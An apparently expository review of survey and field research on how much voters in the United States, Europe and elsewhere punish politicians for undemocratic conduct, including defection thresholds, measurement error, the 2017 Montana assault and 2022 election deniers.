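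Party loyalty is weak in much of Latin America, but many people there also support retaliation. In a 2023 survey of 15 countries, Lupu and colleagues asked whether politicians whom respondents support may act "at the margin of the law" if the other side does. The share who said yes ranged from 28 percent in Colombia to 60 percent in El Salvador, and in most countries people with and without a party answered alike. When the researchers repeated their experiment in Colombia and Peru, however, the other side's earlier offense had smaller effects, and several were too small to detect. They suspect that Americans hear this excuse more often because a two-party system always has an obvious other side.

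A politician who merely accuses the other side may gain less than these figures suggest. An accusation made almost no difference in Bor and Mazepus's American experiment, where respondents also read a reply from the other side. Most of Lupu and colleagues' scenarios presented the earlier offense as a fact, and nobody disputed it in any of them. A reply from the other side may therefore weaken an accusation, just as it weakens a reassurance.

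People may also remember the offenses selectively. *Perceived Democraticness of Parties From Citizens' Perspectives* describes an experiment about Canada's 2022 trucker convoy, a protest against COVID-19 rules. Voters who read about undemocratic behavior by their own party did not think the party any less democratic. Voters who read about such behavior by another party did think worse of that party, but only if they held strong opinions about the convoy. The researchers had not planned this last comparison in advance. If the pattern is general, supporters of both parties can sincerely believe they are only retaliating.

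## Results from other countries, and how many defections defeat a leader

In experiments outside the United States, voters nearly everywhere punish undemocratic conduct, but usually only modestly. They show little sign of punishing it harder than Americans do, even though they often have several serious alternatives to their own party, while Americans have only one, and some have already watched an elected leader dismantle their democracy. Whether modest punishment removes a leader depends on how far ahead he was to begin with.

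### The size of the punishment

*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik, Avramovska and colleagues, 2023) reports a candidate-choice experiment from autumn 2021. In seven European countries, 10,000 people each made 20 choices between two candidates for their national legislature. Some candidates endorsed a violation of democratic principles, such as steering infrastructure money to districts that voted for their party or disciplining judges who criticize the government. Endorsing a violation reduced a candidate's support by 7.8 points on average, which means he lost about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have chosen him.

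In 2020 the Danish political scientist Kristian Frederiksen ran an experiment to test whether people forgive undemocratic politicians who are good at their job. Almost 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea rated candidates who differed in competence and democratic conduct. Undemocratic conduct hurt competent and incompetent candidates alike. But competence mattered so much that respondents in all five countries preferred a competent candidate who broke democratic rules to an incompetent one who kept them.

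Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, reran Frederiksen's analysis, then rebuilt it with their own code, and got the same numbers. The results also held when they dropped the fastest and slowest respondents, or used only the first two of each person's ten choices, although some of the Mexican results became too uncertain to support a conclusion.

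By their estimate, the least competent candidates had about a 26 percent chance of getting the lowest rating if they kept the rules and 30 percent if they broke them. For the most competent candidates, the figures were about 16 and 20 percent. A violation therefore did less than half as much damage as incompetence. Brailey and colleagues did not have the raw data, so they could not have caught mistakes in how it was prepared, and they did not survey new people.

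In *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People*, Frederiksen (2023) combined these answers with four smaller experiments, for a total of about 24,700 people in ten countries. A violation reduced a candidate's support by the equivalent of 3.5 to 5.5 points on average. In individual samples, the reduction ranged from 1.5 to 25.5 points.

Two other experiments are harder to fit with these results. Albertus and Grossman (2021), in *The Americas*, asked people in four countries about a president who replaces disloyal officials or packs the supreme court. In the Hungarian experiment in *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?* (2023), respondents chose between two political leaders who had different views on judges, culture and the economy but no party labels.

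| Experiment | Where and when | People | Violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and Svolik | United States, 2018 | 1,691 | Eight kinds, such as ignoring court rulings | Candidate loses 11.7 points |
| Svolik and colleagues | Seven European countries, 2021 | 10,000 | Eight kinds, such as disciplining critical judges | Candidate loses 10 points in Sweden, 9.2 in Poland, 7.9 in Estonia, 7.8 in Serbia, 7.6 in Germany, 6 to 7 in Spain and Ukraine |
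| Frederiksen | Ten countries, 2020 to 2022 | About 24,700 | Mostly small steps, such as gerrymandering | Candidate loses the equivalent of 3.5 to 5.5 points |
| *Who tolerates democratic backsliding?* | Hungary, 2021 to 2022 | 1,829 | Removing judges who obstruct the government | Respondents choose the leader 25 points less often than one who supports independent courts |
| Albertus and Grossman | Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States, 2020 | About 4,400 per country | Purging officials, packing the supreme court | 11 percent support the purge; 12 percent (Argentina) to about 25 percent (Brazil, United States) support court packing |

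The figures in this table cannot be used to rank countries, because the experiments differed. The Hungarian figure of 25 points looks like the harshest punishment, but it includes a reward for the leader's rival, who actively defends the courts. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, the rival has a harmless item in the same place. The Hungarians also did not have to go against their own party to reject a leader, because they did not know anyone's party. A few months after the experiment, in April 2022, Hungarian voters gave Viktor Orbán his fourth consecutive term.

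Albertus and Grossman's percentages measure approval of events in an unnamed foreign country, where respondents had no candidate to abandon. An approval rate of 11 percent could therefore accompany a large loss of votes or none.

Even the first two rows involve different violations and different competing policies, so the gap between 11.7 and 7.8 points does not show that Americans are more attached to democracy than Europeans. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. Swedes probably punish violations more than Spaniards, but Estonia, Serbia and Germany, which are 0.3 points apart, are too close to rank.

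### Who lets violations pass

Svolik and colleagues found that voters' punishment of undemocratic conduct varied much more within countries than between them. The voters who punished violations least mostly supported what the researchers call the illiberal right. This group covers parties of the extreme, populist or nationalist right, such as Alternative for Germany, Vox in Spain, the Sweden Democrats, and Law and Justice in Poland. For most violations, their supporters punished candidates about half as severely as mainstream voters did. No group rewarded violations, so even these voters did not prefer undemocratic candidates.

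Far-right voters might punish violations less because they care more about other things. A voter who badly wants less immigration gives up more by deserting the candidate who promises it, and in Graham and Svolik's model this is enough to keep her loyal. Svolik and colleagues accept that this partly explains the results in Poland, where opponents of same-sex marriage were especially attached to their position. But in Sweden the left cared about immigration as intensely as the right did, and still punished violations more. In the model's terms, many far-right voters seem to have a smaller δ, the penalty they attach to a violation, as well as strong views on policy.

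Far-right voters were more lenient than the mainstream even toward violations that had nothing to do with Muslims or foreigners. They punished steering infrastructure money to friendly districts half as much as the mainstream did, and encouraging violence against opponents' rallies about 30 percent less. Their leniency therefore wasn't limited to the two violations that a far-right voter may regard as ordinary policy, which were a ban on prayer by Muslims during breaks at work and a ban on foreign funding for organizations that criticize the candidate's party. They punished the funding ban only 11 percent as much as the mainstream did.

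Being in government cannot explain all of this leniency, because supporters of Alternative for Germany, Vox and the Sweden Democrats were lenient too, and those parties were all in opposition. It may explain some of it. Littvay and colleagues found that people in the United States excuse violations when their own side governs, and both Law and Justice in Poland and the nationalist Serbian Progressive Party in Serbia were in power at the time. Sample size is a more serious concern. In a country with 1,000 respondents, a party with 15 percent support contributes about 150 people, so the pattern across countries is more reliable than the figure for any single party.

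The article's title also applies only to Europe, and does not fully hold even there. In Ukraine, supporters of President Volodymyr Zelensky's party, which is not on the far right, were among the most tolerant of undemocratic conduct. None of the seven countries had a left-wing government that was dismantling democracy, as Venezuela did under Hugo Chávez.

Albertus and Grossman's surveys allow a comparison between left and right, because Argentina and Mexico had left-wing presidents in 2020 while Brazil and the United States had right-wing ones. In all four countries, people who had voted for their own president were more willing to approve of the fictional president's conduct. The gap was wider under the right-wing presidents. In the United States, supporters of Donald Trump were 14 to 23 percentage points more likely than other people to approve of purging environmental officials, while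 the gap in Argentina was 5 to 10 points. With two countries on each side, the difference could be due to the particular presidents as easily as to their being left-wing or right-wing.

Nonvoters were the other lenient group in Svolik and colleagues' experiment. In Estonia, Germany, Poland and Sweden, they punished violators only a third to half as much as mainstream voters did, and in Spain only somewhat more than that. In Serbia and Ukraine, however, nonvoters punished violations as much as anyone, a difference that would not be explained by nonvoters generally paying less attention to the survey. Svolik and colleagues suggest that nonvoters in Serbia and Ukraine stay home because they find their elections unfair, whereas those in the other countries have lost interest in democracy.

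Non-voters' leniency toward undemocratic conduct matters little while they stay at home. But when they start voting again, the far right is often among their main choices, so a campaign to raise turnout could help an undemocratic candidate.

Young people are lenient as well. Across his ten countries, Frederiksen estimates that a candidate who commits a violation loses the equivalent of 8 to 12 points among the oldest respondents and only 0.5 to 1 point among the youngest. The punishment rose with age in 15 of the 17 samples, though the increase was clear enough to rule out chance in only 7. He had not designed the experiments to study age, but he used all five of them rather than selecting the ones that fit. The pattern was even stronger in data from eight studies by other researchers.

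Younger people seem to punish undemocratic conduct less because they have other priorities. They often rush through online surveys, and clicking at random would hide any tendency to punish, but Frederiksen found similar results among attentive respondents. Younger people also punished candidates *more* than older people did for restricting immigration, abortion or same-sex marriage, so they were evidently reading.

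The data can't show whether they will keep those priorities, which would take surveys repeated over decades. If people become stricter as they age, today's 20-year-olds will become as strict as their grandparents. If instead each generation keeps the attitudes it grew up with, voters will punish undemocratic conduct less as older generations die. Frederiksen leans toward the second possibility, because young people who did not care about politics yet would have reacted weakly to everything, and they did not.

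### What people would accept in exchange for democracy

In a candidate-choice experiment, voters who tolerate a violation get a party or policy they prefer in return. Other researchers have studied the larger bargain that autocrats offer, in which people give up democratic rights for prosperity or order, by asking respondents which of two imaginary countries they would rather live in.

*Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments, with more than 35,000 people in 32 countries, including Turkey and 15 other autocracies. Each imaginary country in the experiment had or lacked each of three features: free and fair elections, free speech, and limits on the executive. The countries also differed in prosperity, crime, equal pay for women and ethnic diversity.

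Free elections made respondents 16 points more likely to choose a country, and prosperity made them 15 points more likely. Free speech mattered slightly less than prosperity. Limits on the executive mattered much less, and crime had no detectable effect. People would therefore take prosperity over any one democratic feature except elections, but two democratic features together usually raised a country's appeal more than prosperity did, by about 25 points.

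This is convenient for a leader who holds regular elections but removes every check on what he does between them. Neundorf and colleagues conclude that this kind of government appeals to people worldwide. That is probably too strong, because respondents still preferred a country with limits on the executive to one without. They also barely considered these limits when rating how democratic each country was, so many may not have understood what the limits were for. The phrase "no limits on the executive" is abstract and harder to picture than economic hardship.

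Respondents' priorities don't perfectly match what real leaders do, either. According to the V-Dem Institute, leaders who erode democracy attack freedom of expression most often, and respondents valued that freedom almost as much as prosperity.

Neundorf and colleagues recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and in some countries their sample had too many people who were highly educated or interested in politics. This is less worrying because the results were similar across social groups.

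The main dispute is over safety. *Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) reports a similar experiment in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States. Most respondents refused to give up free elections for wealth, better health care or less corruption, but they generally preferred a "very safe" country without free elections to a "very dangerous" one with them.

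The wording may explain why crime mattered so much here and so little to Neundorf and colleagues' respondents. Calling a country "very dangerous" suggests that you or your children might be killed, whereas people in many countries already live with crime as one social problem among several. If so, ordinary crime rates do little to make voters tolerate a leader's undemocratic conduct, and he has more to gain from convincing them that they are in immediate danger.

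In spring 2025, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026, *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*) asked about 14,000 people in eight countries to choose between imaginary societies, each with a specified personal income for the respondent. From these choices, they calculated how much extra income would make up for losing free elections. The average American would need two to three times the country's average income, while the average respondent in urban China would need between a quarter and a third of the average income there.

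The amount of money people would need to accept losing free elections depends partly on how rich they are. Suppose two people both feel that losing free elections is as bad as having their income cut in half. Someone with $1,000 a month would need another $1,000 to make up for it, and someone with $5,000 would need another $5,000. They care equally about elections, but the richer person needs more money because an extra dollar means less to her. Adserà and colleagues found this pattern in their data and suggest that it helps explain why democracy survives better in rich countries.

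But wealth does not explain the differences between countries. Free elections raised a society's appeal by more than 25 points in Argentina, Mexico and the United States, but by at most 10 in China and India. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to say in a survey that they want free elections, but that would not explain the Indian result. Chu and colleagues, who also surveyed India, found little difference between their six countries, so the two teams disagree about how much attachment to elections varies between countries.

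The results are consistent for Americans, who valued elections highly in both experiments. In a third, earlier experiment, Adserà, Arenas and Boix found that people in Brazil, France and the United States would accept living in a country without democratic elections only if their income at least tripled.

That commitment can weaken when times are hard. *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?* (2025) reports that Americans' support for the rule of law, political equality and free expression fell markedly in scenarios that included economic disadvantage. But Neundorf and colleagues found that people who were actually struggling financially gave democracy the same priority relative to prosperity as people who were comfortable. A vivid description of hardship may have a stronger effect than hardship people have grown used to.

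Americans who would demand a fortune to give up elections will still vote for an undemocratic candidate to keep the other party out. These results are compatible, because a candidate who wants to close a few polling stations isn't proposing to abolish elections, and a voter can reasonably expect democracy to survive him. She may judge each later step the same way.

### How many defections are enough

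Voters who disapprove of a leader remove him only if enough of them defect to cost him his majority.

Suppose a violation lowers a candidate's vote share by 3.5 points, Graham and Svolik's estimate for their most realistic contests. A candidate who would otherwise have won by 52 to 48 now loses by 48.5 to 51.5. With the same loss of votes, a candidate who would have won by 55 to 45 still wins by 51.5 to 48.5. In a two-candidate race, a 3.5-point loss defeats only candidates who would otherwise have received less than 53.5 percent. A loss of 7.8 points, the European average, defeats anyone who would have received less than 57.8 percent.

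The same threshold can be expressed as a defection rate. If a candidate with a clean record would win *s* percent of the vote, and a share *d* of his supporters switch to his opponent, he loses when

*s*(1 − *d*) < 50

He therefore loses when *d* is larger than 1 − 50/*s*. If the defectors stay at home instead, he loses only when his remaining votes fall below his opponent's 100 − *s*, which takes twice as many of them:

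| Vote share with a clean record | Defections that defeat him if they switch | Defections that defeat him if they stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 52 percent | 3.8 percent of his supporters | 7.7 percent |
| 55 percent | 9.1 percent | 18.2 percent |
| 60 percent | 16.7 percent | 33.3 percent |
| 75 percent | 33.3 percent | 66.7 percent |

The candidate who started at 52 percent would survive if the voters he lost stayed at home, by 48.5 votes to 48.

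A leader can lose votes only from his own supporters, but the averages in the cross-national table include people who would never have voted for him. The average makes a far-right leader in Europe look easier to defeat than he is, because his own voters punish violations less than other people do.

Graham and Svolik applied this reasoning to the US House of Representatives, where most districts lean heavily toward one party. They concluded that in the vast majority of districts, a candidate of the stronger party could openly violate a democratic principle and still win.

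This is alarming for anyone who relies on voters to remove individual politicians, but it exaggerates how safe a party's national leaders are. A party's majority can depend on a handful of close districts. Suppose a party holds 225 of the 435 House seats and won 15 of them with less than 53.5 percent of the vote. If voters punished all its candidates by 3.5 points for something its president did, it would keep 210 seats and lose its majority, even though more than 96 percent of districts would not change hands. Nobody knows whether voters would punish every candidate for the president's conduct, since the experiments tested candidates who had committed the violation themselves.

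A leader can also lower the share of the vote he needs to stay in power. If he first redraws the districts so that his party keeps its majority with 47 percent of the vote, the party can fall from 52 to 48.5 percent and he still keeps power. Voters may therefore be able to remove him only by punishing that first violation.

In countries with proportional representation, disappointed voters can move to a smaller party on the same side, which is easier than crossing to the opposition but may not change the government. If the leader's party has 40 percent and its ally has 12, and 3.5 points move from the leader's party to the ally, the coalition still has 52 percent. But the ally gains bargaining power, which it might use to stop the leader.

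Voters could also support removing a leader between elections, but many oppose doing so. Albertus and Grossman found that most respondents disapproved of court packing, yet about 60 to 65 percent opposed impeaching the president for it. Those opposed preferred to leave the matter to the next election, which the president may have tilted in his favor by then.

Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, is more optimistic about long-standing democracies. He argues that researchers should measure what share of partisans stay with their own party's candidate when that candidate is undemocratic and the other party's candidate respects democracy. He reanalyzed earlier experiments and concluded that enough partisans in long-standing democracies defect to make democratic decline highly unlikely. He was worried about new democracies with very popular leaders. In his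 own experiment in the Philippines, just before the 2022 presidential election, 67 percent of the incumbent's supporters stayed loyal to an undemocratic candidate.

Most politicians would lose their majority if a third of their supporters defected. By the table above, a leader could keep one only if about 75 percent of voters had backed him to begin with. At 67 percent loyalty, a leader who started with 80 percent of voters would keep 54 percent of the vote, while one who started with 55 percent would keep 37 percent. So the Philippine figure is alarming only when the incumbent is dominant, which is why Scoggins confines his warning to such leaders.

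His reassurance about old democracies is harder to accept. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, 54.8 percent of partisans stayed with an undemocratic candidate of their own party, so about 45 percent voted for the other side. But about 37 percent voted for the other side even when neither candidate had committed a violation, largely because the experiment assigned platforms at random. The violation accounts for only 8 of the 45 points. If 95 percent of partisans would otherwise support their party's candidate in a real election, and a violation again lowered that share by 8 points, 87 percent would stay, far more than in the Philippines.

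The V-Dem Institute now lists the United States and the United Kingdom among the countries moving toward autocracy, which also counts against the prediction.

In *When democratic experience distorts democracy*, Frederiksen uses data from 43 countries and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Scoggins. He finds that citizens punish governments for violations in young democracies but not in old ones. His explanation is that people who have never lost a democracy come to believe that they can't. They trust the authorities, expect somebody else to deal with any threat, and worry more about taxes.

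Other evidence suggests that people in old democracies do care. Neundorf and colleagues found that democratic features mattered about 10 points more to people in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States than to people elsewhere. In Krishnarajan's surveys, Danes and Norwegians were the least likely to excuse a violation that advanced policies they supported. The findings may conflict because an experiment shows the violation next to the candidate's name, so even a complacent voter sees it. In ordinary life, she has to notice it herself and believe that it matters.

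## Do survey answers predict what voters do?

Unlike respondents in most experiments, real voters may hear their own party deny the violation, and they have to live under whoever wins. Some of these differences make surveys overstate how much undemocratic conduct people tolerate when they vote, and others make surveys understate it.

### Invented and real violations

Most of the experiments concern hypothetical conduct by invented politicians. *Democratic transgressions embedded in reality* (2026) tested how much this matters by surveying the same people twice in the United States, Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico and India. The first survey covered both violations that had really happened and the kind of hypothetical conduct used in earlier surveys. Support for the real violations was substantially higher, so surveys about invented conduct probably understate tolerance.

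One likely reason is that supporters of a real leader have often heard his conduct justified for months, whereas an unnamed politician who closes polling stations in a survey question has no defenders. Another possibility is that leaders choose violations their supporters will accept, in which case support for real violations would be higher even if people judged real and invented conduct by the same standard. Either way, the higher figure is more useful for predicting what a leader can get away with.

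In the second survey, the researchers tried to reduce support for both kinds of conduct and had more success with the real violations. This is a little surprising, since opinions about real leaders might be expected to be firmer. Perhaps people know less about a particular event than they think, so new information can still change their minds. In the Danish version of the article, *Udemokratisk adfærd fra den virkelige verden* ("Undemocratic behavior from the real world"), the researchers recommend that others consider using real violations too, especially to measure how many people support such conduct or to study how to reduce that support. The reduction may not last. In Voelkel and colleagues' large trial, most of the effect on support for undemocratic practices had disappeared after two weeks.

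### Careless answers

Survey respondents also misread rows, lose patience or click on the wrong candidate. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such mistakes happen by asking the same question twice.

Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published conjoint experiments with new respondents, on subjects ranging from housing developments to political candidates. Each person chose between two options five times, then saw the first pair again with the positions swapped. On average, people made the same choice only 77 percent of the time, while choosing at random would have produced 50 percent. The researchers had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and none of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

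Suppose each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

(1 − τ)² + τ²

If people agree with themselves 75 percent of the time, τ is about 0.15.

Mistakes of this kind shrink the measured punishment. In an invented example, 80 of 100 voters truly prefer a candidate when his record is clean, and 60 do after he commits a violation, so the true punishment is 20 points. If 15 percent of answers are reversed, the candidate with a clean record loses 12 of his 80 supporters and gains 3 of the other 20 voters, which leaves him with 71. After the violation, he loses 9 of his 60 supporters and gains 6 of the other 40 voters, which leaves him with 57. The measured punishment is then 14 points. In general, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied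 by 1 − 2τ, where τ is the share of answers reversed. In this example, the multiplier is 0.7.

Careless answers make voters look more tolerant of undemocratic conduct than they are. If Graham and Svolik's respondents were equally unreliable, the true punishment in their experiment would be roughly 17 points instead of 11.7, and 5 points instead of 3.5 in the most realistic contests. The share of partisans who deserted an undemocratic co-partisan would rise from 13 percent to about 17 percent.

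This is only partly reassuring, because the correction enlarges the effects of party and policy by the same factor and so doesn't change how much democracy matters relative to them. The correction may also be too large. A voter torn between two candidates could choose differently on two occasions without making a mistake, and she would be just as unpredictable in a real election. Clayton and colleagues assume everyone has one fixed preference, so they count her change of mind as an error.

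Careless answers have the opposite effect when researchers ask directly about something few people support. Suppose 2 percent of people support burning down a party's offices. If 5 percent of respondents click at random on a five-point scale, and two of the five options count as support, the survey will show 3.9 percent in favor, almost twice the true figure.

### Few Americans say they want violations

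Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, took precautions against this. They surveyed 1,000 Americans a week from September 2022 to October 2023, 64,000 in all, and discarded almost 19,000 who failed an attention check. The remaining respondents said whether they agreed with four statements, each worded so that the violation would benefit their own party:

| Statement | Share who agree |
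|---|---|
| The government should be able to censor media that attack my party more than the other one | 18.5 percent |
| When a candidate of my party questions an election result, others in the party should put it above election rules and the Constitution | 15.7 percent |
| Officials of my party should sometimes consider ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party's presidents appointed | 12.2 percent |
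| My party should reduce the number of polling stations in areas that support the other party | 8.4 percent |

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers. Each party was more tolerant on two of the four statements. The largest difference, 5.2 percentage points, was on loyalty to the party in a disputed election, which 19.8 percent of Republicans supported. People who agreed with any of the statements usually agreed with only one, so few seem to hold a general antidemocratic outlook. Support for political violence was even lower, from 3 percent for throwing rocks at protesters to 1.7 percent for murder.

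The choice of statements partly explains why support looks so rare. Holliday and colleagues also asked whether a president should get around Congress by issuing executive orders, but they left the answers out of their main results because they consider this a minor violation. Littvay and colleagues found that 71 percent of Republicans supported it in 2020.

Politicians were much more willing than voters to break the rules. Of the 211 House Republicans who voted on certifying the 2020 presidential election, 139 (66 percent) supported objections to the result. Yet people whose representative had supported an objection or publicly denied the result were no more likely than other Americans to favor party loyalty over the Constitution. Holliday and colleagues conclude that these politicians were not following their constituents' wishes, and that democratic backsliding does not need public support.

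That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The survey statement was about putting party above the Constitution, while the representatives said they were defending a fair election. A Republican who believed the election had been stolen could reject the survey statement and still approve of the vote. Many may have been in this position, since Holliday and colleagues cite a poll in which only 44 percent of Republicans trusted election outcomes in 2022.

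### People who neither agree nor disagree

Holliday and colleagues grouped people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" with those who disagreed. Hall, Solomon and Leigh, in *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy*, argue that this hides many voters who will tolerate a violation. They analyzed surveys of more than 48,000 Americans from September 2022 to July 2025. About 1 in 10 said that politicians should put their party above the Constitution, but about another 25 percent were neutral. On some questions, as many as 52 percent were neutral.

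These answers also help explain why Druckman and Voelkel and colleagues measured average support for violations at 26 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100, while Holliday and colleagues' survey found only 8 to 18 percent support. Suppose 10 percent of people agree with a violation, 25 percent are neutral, 35 percent disagree and 30 percent strongly disagree. If these answers count as 75, 50, 25 and 0, the average is about 29, although only 10 percent of people support the violation. Neutral people contribute more to this average than supporters do.

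Hall and colleagues also ran experiments with invented candidates, in which only people who explicitly opposed undemocratic practices punished candidates for endorsing them. People who were neutral about these practices voted much like those who supported them.

In *The overlooked threat of democratic neutrality in the USA*, researchers asked neutral respondents to explain their neutrality. Some said they didn't know enough, others said it depended on the situation, and others were fed up with politics altogether. Someone who says it depends on the situation might still oppose a flagrant violation that someone who has given up on politics might not notice.

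Carelessness could produce the same pattern. Inattentive respondents often pick the middle option, and they would also overlook the violation when choosing between candidates. They would appear neutral and tolerant whatever they think about democracy. Hall and colleagues' finding would still matter if these people vote as carelessly as they answer surveys, but many of them may not vote.

Nearly two-thirds of Americans were neutral toward or supported at least one undemocratic practice. This most alarming figure also needs care, because the share grows with the number of questions. If 15 percent of people gave a neutral or supportive answer to each of six unrelated questions, 62 percent would do so at least once, even though 85 percent opposed each practice.

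Hall and colleagues suggest that tolerant voters help undemocratic politicians most in primaries, where a third of the electorate can be enough to win. But Holliday and colleagues found that the kinds of people who tend to vote in primaries, such as older people and those who follow politics closely, were generally less willing than others to put party above the Constitution.

Even without neutral voters, a leader could survive conduct that few people support, because most of his supporters who disapprove may still vote for him. A leader who would normally win 52 of 100 votes would still win by 51 to 49 if 30 of his supporters opposed the violation but only 1 of them switched to his opponent.

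### What happened when voters learned about corruption

Researchers have used both surveys and real elections to test whether voters punish corrupt politicians. In a field experiment, they give some voters information about real politicians before an election, for example by leaflet or text message, and compare how people vote with and without it. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined many experiments of both kinds. Corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points of vote share in survey experiments and zero in field experiments.

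If the same were true of undemocratic conduct, even the modest punishments measured in surveys would be large overestimates. According to Incerti, surveys may exaggerate how much voters punish corruption because respondents know they are supposed to condemn it, and they lose nothing by rejecting a politician who doesn't exist.

Field experiments may err in the other direction, because many voters never read the leaflet and some who do already know what it says. If a fifth of voters read it and half of those learn something new, the leaflet informs only a tenth of voters. If each of them became 10 percentage points less likely to support the politician, his vote share would fall by just 1 point, which a field experiment could easily miss. Incerti therefore doubts that either number is correct.

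The warning applies less to candidate-choice experiments, because much of the corruption research used simple stories in which respondents gave up nothing by rejecting the corrupt politician. Incerti recommends judging conjoint experiments by realistic combinations of traits instead of by the average effect of one trait, as Graham and Svolik did when they discarded their least realistic contests. Clayton and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that conjoint experiments match real behavior well and reduce the temptation to give socially acceptable answers.

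### An assault on the eve of an election

Graham and Svolik also looked for evidence in a real election. In May 2017, Montana held a special election for its only US House seat. The evening before, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian* who had been pressing him about health care. The attack dominated the news that night, and the state's three largest newspapers withdrew their endorsements of Gianforte the next morning. He still beat the Democrat, Rob Quist, by 50.2 to 44.1 percent, and a Libertarian won the rest.

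The timing created something close to an experiment. About 70 percent of Montana's registered voters were absentee voters, who had cast their ballots before the assault. People who voted on election day could know about it. The two groups differ in other ways, so Graham and Svolik compared how each had changed since the previous House election in November 2016. These invented numbers show the method:

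| Republican share of the two-party vote | 2016 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absentee voters | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| Election-day voters | 60 | 51.4 | −8.6 |

The Republican lost 5 points among people who voted before the assault, so without the assault he would presumably have lost about 5 among the others as well. The additional 3.6 points he lost among them are the estimated effect of the assault. This method is called *difference-in-differences*.

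Only five of Montana's 56 counties had counted absentee and election-day ballots separately in both years. Graham and Svolik estimate that, in those counties' 87 precincts, the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the two-party vote among election-day voters by 3.6 percentage points. His share fell most in politically moderate precincts and less where Republicans were stronger. In some heavily Republican precincts, his support held up better among election-day voters than among absentee voters.

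This is close to the 3.5 points from the most realistic contests in their survey experiment. The match could easily be luck, because the survey estimate is so imprecise. But their model also predicts the weaker reaction in Republican precincts, which appeared in actual votes.

By a rough estimate, Gianforte would still have won if everyone had known about the assault. The two main candidates split the vote about 53.2 to 46.8. If 70 percent of the ballots came from absentee voters, and they too had punished him by 3.6 points, he would have lost another 2.5 points and won by about 50.7 to 49.3. This assumes that the whole state would have reacted like the five counties.

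Several things could have distorted the estimate. Election-day voters also saw the last weeks of the campaign, which many absentee voters did not. If something else in those weeks hurt Gianforte, the estimate overstates the effect of the assault. Some election-day voters may not have heard the news, though, and others had only a few hours to reconsider a choice they had made long before. The punishment might have been larger after a week of coverage, or smaller if Republican politicians had spent that week defending him.

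An assault on a reporter is also an odd test of support for democracy. Graham and Svolik interpret it as a sign that Gianforte did not respect the press, but they acknowledge that voters may simply have thought worse of his character. People in their survey punished personal misconduct more than undemocratic conduct, so voters might have reacted less if Gianforte had proposed a legal restriction on reporters instead of attacking one.

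### Candidates who denied the 2020 result

The 2022 midterm elections were a test with a clearer link to democracy. Many Republican candidates falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. *Election-Denying Republican Candidates Underperformed in the 2022 Midterms* (Malzahn and Hall, 2024) compared these candidates with other Republicans on the same state's ballot, using lists from two news organizations and a pro-democracy group to identify them.

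Republican candidates for statewide office who denied the result received about 3.2 percentage points less of the vote than those who did not. The estimate ranged from 2.0 to 4.5 points, depending on the list and the method. The difference is small, but the winner got less than 53 percent of the two-party vote in 20 of the statewide races that year.

Malzahn and Hall found no such difference in elections to the House of Representatives. Their best estimate of the penalty is zero, and a penalty of more than 0.6 points is unlikely. They suggest that denial matters more in statewide races because governors, attorneys general and secretaries of state have direct power over elections. House districts also tend to be more partisan, so candidates have fewer lukewarm supporters to lose, as in Montana's Republican precincts.

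A statewide ballot also makes it easy to punish one candidate, because a Republican can reject an election denier for secretary of state and still vote for her party's candidates for governor and senator. Ruth, the hypothetical Democrat who stays with an undemocratic candidate because she thinks the Republican would be worse, would find it easier to abandon him if he were running for a minor office than if he were running for president.

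*The Electoral Impact of Election Denial* (Split Ticket, 2023) also reported a penalty. In five closely fought races for secretary of state, candidates who believed conspiracy theories about the 2020 election underperformed by an average of 7 points. If Split Ticket measured performance by the margin between the two candidates, as election analysts often do, the penalty is 3.5 points of vote share, which is close to Malzahn and Hall's estimate. If it measured vote share instead, the larger penalty may reflect the attention those races received or a secretary of state's direct control over elections.

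States United's *Election Denier Penalty Data Dashboard* (2023) compares the same offices in 2018 and 2022. Turnout was no different in races with an election denier, so States United concludes that most of the votes deniers lost went to their opponents. That would make the electoral check stronger, because a voter who switches hurts a candidate more than one who abstains. But turnout would also have been no different if some Republicans had stayed at home and an equal number of extra Democrats had voted to defeat the denier.

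None of these figures shows what would happen if a given candidate started or stopped denying the result. Election deniers may have been less experienced or more extreme in other ways, which would exaggerate the penalty. For example, no denier who ran for secretary of state had the advantage of already holding the office. But comparing Republicans with each other misses any votes the whole party lost because of its association with Trump's claims, which would make the penalty look too small.

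Primaries did little to stop these candidates. Malzahn and Hall estimate that election deniers did about 2 points better than their rivals in Republican primaries for statewide office, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Politicians who accepted the 2020 result sometimes suffered. Tom Rice, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his primary to a candidate who fully denied the result, and three other House Republicans who might have faced such a challenger retired.

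### Governments that lost

Since 2023, voters in Poland and Hungary have removed governments that had weakened their countries' democracies, and American voters have taken both houses of Congress away from the president's party. In each case, voters had other reasons to be dissatisfied.

In Poland, Law and Justice fell from 43.6 percent of the vote in 2019 to 35.4 percent in October 2023. It remained the largest party, but three opposition groups together won a majority of seats and formed a government under Donald Tusk. Law and Justice had interfered with the media and the courts, but it had also presided over high inflation, and a court full of its appointees had banned almost all abortions.

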